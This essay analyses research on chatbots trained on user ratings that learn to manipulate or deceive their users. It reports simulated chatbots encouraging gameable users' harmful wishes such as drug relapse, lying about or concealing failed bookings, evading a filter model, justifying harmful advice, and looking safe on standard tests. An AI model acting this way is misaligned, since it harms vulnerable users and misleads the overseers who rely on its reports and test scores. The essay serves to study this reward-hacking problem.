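The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose that how strongly a reply endorses the user's plan follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.5 with the score. The highest-scoring sixteenth of replies then averages about one standard deviation above the mean in endorsement. If training makes the chatbot reply like those examples, and its replies stay as varied as before, the mean rises by about one standard deviation per round. After five rounds, the typical reply endorses the plan so strongly that the original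 model would have given one like it about once in 3.5 million attempts, even though no reply that extreme had to appear in the first round.

Noise slows this climb but doesn't stop it. If the correlation were only 0.05, the average would move 0.1 standard deviations per round. With 40 good examples in a booking round, chance would also move it by about 0.16 in either direction, so the change would usually be undetectable in a single round. After 50 rounds, or 32,000 conversations, the steady movement would total 5 standard deviations and the random movement about 1.1. Real training would need more conversations than this, because it moves more cautiously and replies tend to become less varied as it proceeds. Still, a habit that can grow gradually may be much easier to learn than one that has to appear all at once, and the large estimates for rare behaviour apply mainly to the latter.

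An attempt to filter out harmful examples supports this account. Before each round, GPT-4o-mini read the selected conversations and removed those it judged harmful. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the remaining conversations were much milder than what the chatbot usually wrote. The chatbot still came to produce harmful replies consistently, even though it had trained only on borderline cases that the filter judged harmless. It appears to have learned what kind of reply raised the scores and taken it further than any of its examples did.

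That differs from the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, in which rare phrases that went with bad answers died out. Encouragement has mild, harmless versions that lead to stronger ones, whereas a phrase such as "python" is either present or absent.

In the booking-assistance setting, filtering changed the form of the manipulation more than it reduced the amount. The chatbot stopped claiming that a failed booking had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking. When asked about a film festival, it said that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested starting with something shorter. The filter model had difficulty detecting this as manipulation, even though the researchers had shown it the failed booking and told it that hiding errors was deceptive.

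### Finding the receptive few

Most people would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues also ran therapy-talk with a mix of gameable users, who wanted validation, and users who wanted to be told to stop. The chatbot could see a short file on each user, and the files of gameable users included traits such as depending too much on the therapist's advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged those users' harmful wishes and treated the rest appropriately.

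If the mixed runs used the same sampling, only about 40 to 80 of the 1,920 to 3,840 conversations in a round were with gameable users, and at most about 1,500 in a full run. The total for a full run is of the same order as the 600 that the earlier calculation gave for a receptive minority the model can recognise, although the simulated lift was probably larger than the calculation assumed. The model had to recognise the gameable users. If it had encouraged everybody, it would have pleased one user in 50 and displeased the other 49, and training would have removed the habit.

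Further runs changed the clues, with half of the users gameable:

| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Opening messages that made it fairly clear | Learned faster than with the original files |
| Opening messages that barely differed | Hard to tell apart after one message, no trouble after two |
| Nothing at first, only later messages | 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users harmful, 20 per cent with the others |
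| Favourite colour, red or blue | Learned faster than with files that called users gullible |

The colour result shows that the clue can be meaningless, as long as it correlates with how people rate. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" even slowed learning, because it made the safety-trained model more careful. But these runs had 25 times as many gameable users as the 2 per cent run. When clues are faint and gameable users are rare, the chatbot has to distinguish them from many similar users, and most of those it picks will be the wrong ones. The experiments did not test faint clues and rare gameable users together.

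A chatbot can more easily learn to influence its raters when they are its own users than when they are paid. A model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users who give feedback also wrote the messages the model is replying to, so it has some information about them, and some products also store their earlier chats. Paid raters reveal similar information when they hold the conversation themselves.

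### When the user acts on the advice

Action-advice comes closest to influence through user state. For example, a user might be unsure whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the chatbot's first reply, GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the user now is to try it, and the simulation randomly decides whether they do, with a probability based on that estimate. The user then reports the decision and how it felt, and the chatbot replies again. The simulation gives users who go ahead a good experience, and the rating model is instructed to rate by feeling, so an encouraging first reply can raise the score of the second.

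The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead much more often than before training. So a chatbot can learn quickly from a delayed effect that depends on what the user does between two replies. But encouragement had a large effect on whether users went ahead, and going ahead had a large effect on their next rating. For example, if encouragement raises the chance that a user goes ahead from 30 to 80 per cent, and a user who has just enjoyed something rates the next reply 2 points higher out of 10, the second score rises by 1 point on average. The trust-building remark, by contrast, had an assumed lift of 0.02 standard deviations.

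The result doesn't show that the model learned from the delayed effect. The first reply is also scored, and the simulated users dislike replies that refuse to engage, so encouragement may have been rewarded immediately as well. Action-advice is also the only environment in which the untrained model sometimes behaved badly, so training had existing behavior to strengthen. Counting only the second score would separate the delayed reward from the immediate one. So would giving the users who go ahead the same experience as those who don't, which would remove only the delayed reward.

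Real feedback may also teach a chatbot to avoid encouraging bad decisions, if users report back after making them. In the Claude data described earlier, people who appeared to have acted against their own values gave fewer thumbs up than average. Williams and colleagues argue that a chatbot might still learn which users are likely to have a good experience in the short term and encourage only them.

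The researchers also ran exploratory experiments with conversations of up to 10 steps, but training was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. A sceptic can fairly cite this result, since influence that works by changing the user's state should benefit most from extra turns. Williams and colleagues attribute the result to their training method, which they say does not optimise well enough over many steps, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

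Both readings go beyond the evidence. The experiment compared against short conversations, in which the chatbot already behaved very badly, so finding no increase does not show that there was no manipulation. Dilution by extra turns also seems too small to explain the failure. It multiplies N by at most about 10, and with lifts this large N starts in the hundreds or low thousands. Something else probably went wrong, such as the simulated conversations drifting off course. Critics and other methods for crediting single turns have improved a good deal since, so someone could now repeat the test.

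### Safety data and standard tests

Developers who train on user feedback would also train on other data, which might limit the harmful habits. Williams and colleagues mixed comparisons from two public safety datasets into every round. This had little effect on therapy-talk, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data. The incentive for harmful behaviour is specific to certain users and requests, and general examples of harmless behaviour seem to leave it largely unchanged.

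The safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which made it look better than it was. Without them, training on feedback often left scores on two public sycophancy tests and one toxicity test unchanged, even when every simulated user was gameable. With 2 per cent gameable users, the differences disappeared. Those tests contain nothing like a trusting user who wants permission to relapse, so unchanged scores are weak evidence that a chatbot trained on real ratings has not learned to influence people. A better check would use messages like those the chatbot saw in training, which only the developer has.

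The harmful habits carried over easily to topics left out of training, and sometimes to other environments. For example, a chatbot trained only on action-advice consistently lied about failed bookings. The one-logit model left open whether ratings in one topic count towards learning a habit in another. Here they did, at least in part, which lowers the number of conversations needed for each topic.

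When the researchers let a trained therapy chatbot reason before replying, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. According to its notes in one test, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill this particular user, but the chatbot still argued in nearly every sample that he should take it. Training had never included such reasoning. The reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies, but it fits the view that a model can learn a habit from ratings alone and justify it afterwards.

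### Raters who cannot check the answer

Williams and colleagues had no human participants and cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) for evidence with real people. That study trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing these people but did not improve the answers. Wen and colleagues attributed this effect to a standard training procedure.

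For the story questions, the reward came from a model fitted either to the task or to votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, it came from running the two easiest tests. People did not rate individual training examples, so the study examines what a model learns from a fixed, imperfect substitute for human judgment, whose errors are systematic rather than random.

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the story results. They read the study's code and found two serious problems. The program cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered. The reward model also never saw the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. The model trained this way gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98 per cent of its answers.

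Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup that used Chatbot Arena votes. They supplied full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at around 50. Reward rose with accuracy, so they no longer saw the model gaining reward without giving better answers.

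Their test is narrower than the headline suggests, because they repaired only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with people. On the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off at the end, but they would be surprised if this explained most of the effect there. They attribute the misleading behaviour entirely to the missing story text, but one of their own runs is evidence against that. When they removed the full stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The change of model or the added reasoning must therefore have made a difference too.

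*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's group, who argue that many training programs cut long texts and that a reward model without the story resembles a person who has no time to check a long document. Companies with large computing budgets can avoid the first limitation. The second point is more persuasive for a chatbot's users, who often cannot check what it tells them, but the group did not state in the original paper that the reward model lacked the story.

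The dispute is more about premise 3 than about noise. With the stories cut off, the model could not become more accurate, so it could raise its reward only by arguing more convincingly. With the full stories, it could raise its reward a lot by becoming more accurate, and it did. A chatbot is in the first situation whenever neither it nor its user can tell which answer is better, as when the baker asks whether his shop will still be open in five years. His rating then reflects how the answer makes him feel rather than how good it is.

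Carroll worked on both the simulation study and the critique. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that user feedback has already led deployed systems to do so, which is consistent with OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. They dispute how far standard training on paid raters' judgments produces misleading behaviour in practice. The simulation study has lost some of its support from human experiments because of a flaw in those experiments, not in the simulation.

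### Rewarding the user's state directly

Two projects from 2026, MICA and EIBench, avoid sparse rewards by rewarding the model at each turn based on a simulated user's emotional state. Premise 1 then no longer applies, because every reply has its own reward. The reward also measures change in the user directly, so changing the user is no longer an indirect way to get a higher rating.

The difference in learning speed could be very large. The trust-building remark shifted the user's state by 0.1 standard deviations, and its lift was that shift multiplied by a slope of 0.2. When the reward is the state itself, the slope is 1, and the required number of conversations falls by a factor of 25. Rewarding each turn separately also removes the twelvefold dilution in a 12-turn chat. Together these changes would reduce the 2.5 million ratings calculated earlier to about 8,400, if the simulation's measure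 of the shift were no noisier than before.

Many people would want a chatbot to make an unhappy user feel better, and training on mood scores can serve that purpose. But a mood score doesn't distinguish between a baker who feels better because he has found a cheaper shop and one who feels better because the chatbot has told him his rent problem will go away on its own. Success with such a reward would show that language models can learn to shift a simulated person's state, but not that they learn this from satisfaction ratings, whose weak relationship to influence is part of what protects users.

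Earlier simulations of recommender systems fall between the two cases. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a simple recommender on simulated readers, and it learned to polarise them early so that later recommendations would succeed more reliably. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also found that recommenders trained for long-term engagement shifted simulated users' preferences in undesirable ways. Both studies show that a learner can find a strategy that works over many steps, which the 10-step chatbot runs did not show. Learning was easier in these simulations, however, because the recommender received a signal after each recommendation and had few actions to choose from. The researchers also set how readily the simulated users' preferences would change.

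### Simulated and real users

The simulated users differ from the people measured earlier in ways that mostly make it easier for a chatbot to learn to influence them. Real participants liked moderately flattering replies but gave lower ratings to the most flattering ones, whereas the political chatbot's ratings kept rising as it agreed with more extreme views. Lower ratings for the most flattering replies would stop a chatbot from becoming as flattering as possible. Real users also rate few conversations, and for their own reasons, while a simulated user follows one fixed instruction and does not get bored.

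Williams and colleagues argue that some people would give this kind of feedback, not that their users are typical. They expect it because people like to have their views confirmed, rate before the harm shows, and can't see everything the chatbot does, and because a few may deliberately reward bad behaviour. Since the chatbot learned to target 2 per cent of its users, they think it is enough that such a minority exists. This is a good argument about who could be affected, but it does not settle how fast a real company would reach the same result, because it also assumes that users' reactions are as strong and noiseless as in the experiment.

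They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on forms of user feedback, including one run by Chai Research. They think this training could have contributed. The coincidence is suggestive, but companion apps also attract lonely users and may do less safety training, so these cases can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

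A more direct test would keep the simulation and change only the simulated users. The researchers have published their code, so others could draw a single rating from the model's probabilities instead of averaging them, weaken the instructions until praise raised a rating by as little as it does in trials with people, and ask for one score after 12 turns. If the effect were as small as that of a single compliment, even one-turn conversations would need about 194,000 runs to give a meaningful result. Simulating that many would take only computing time, while 40 paid raters would need about a year to rate as many conversations.
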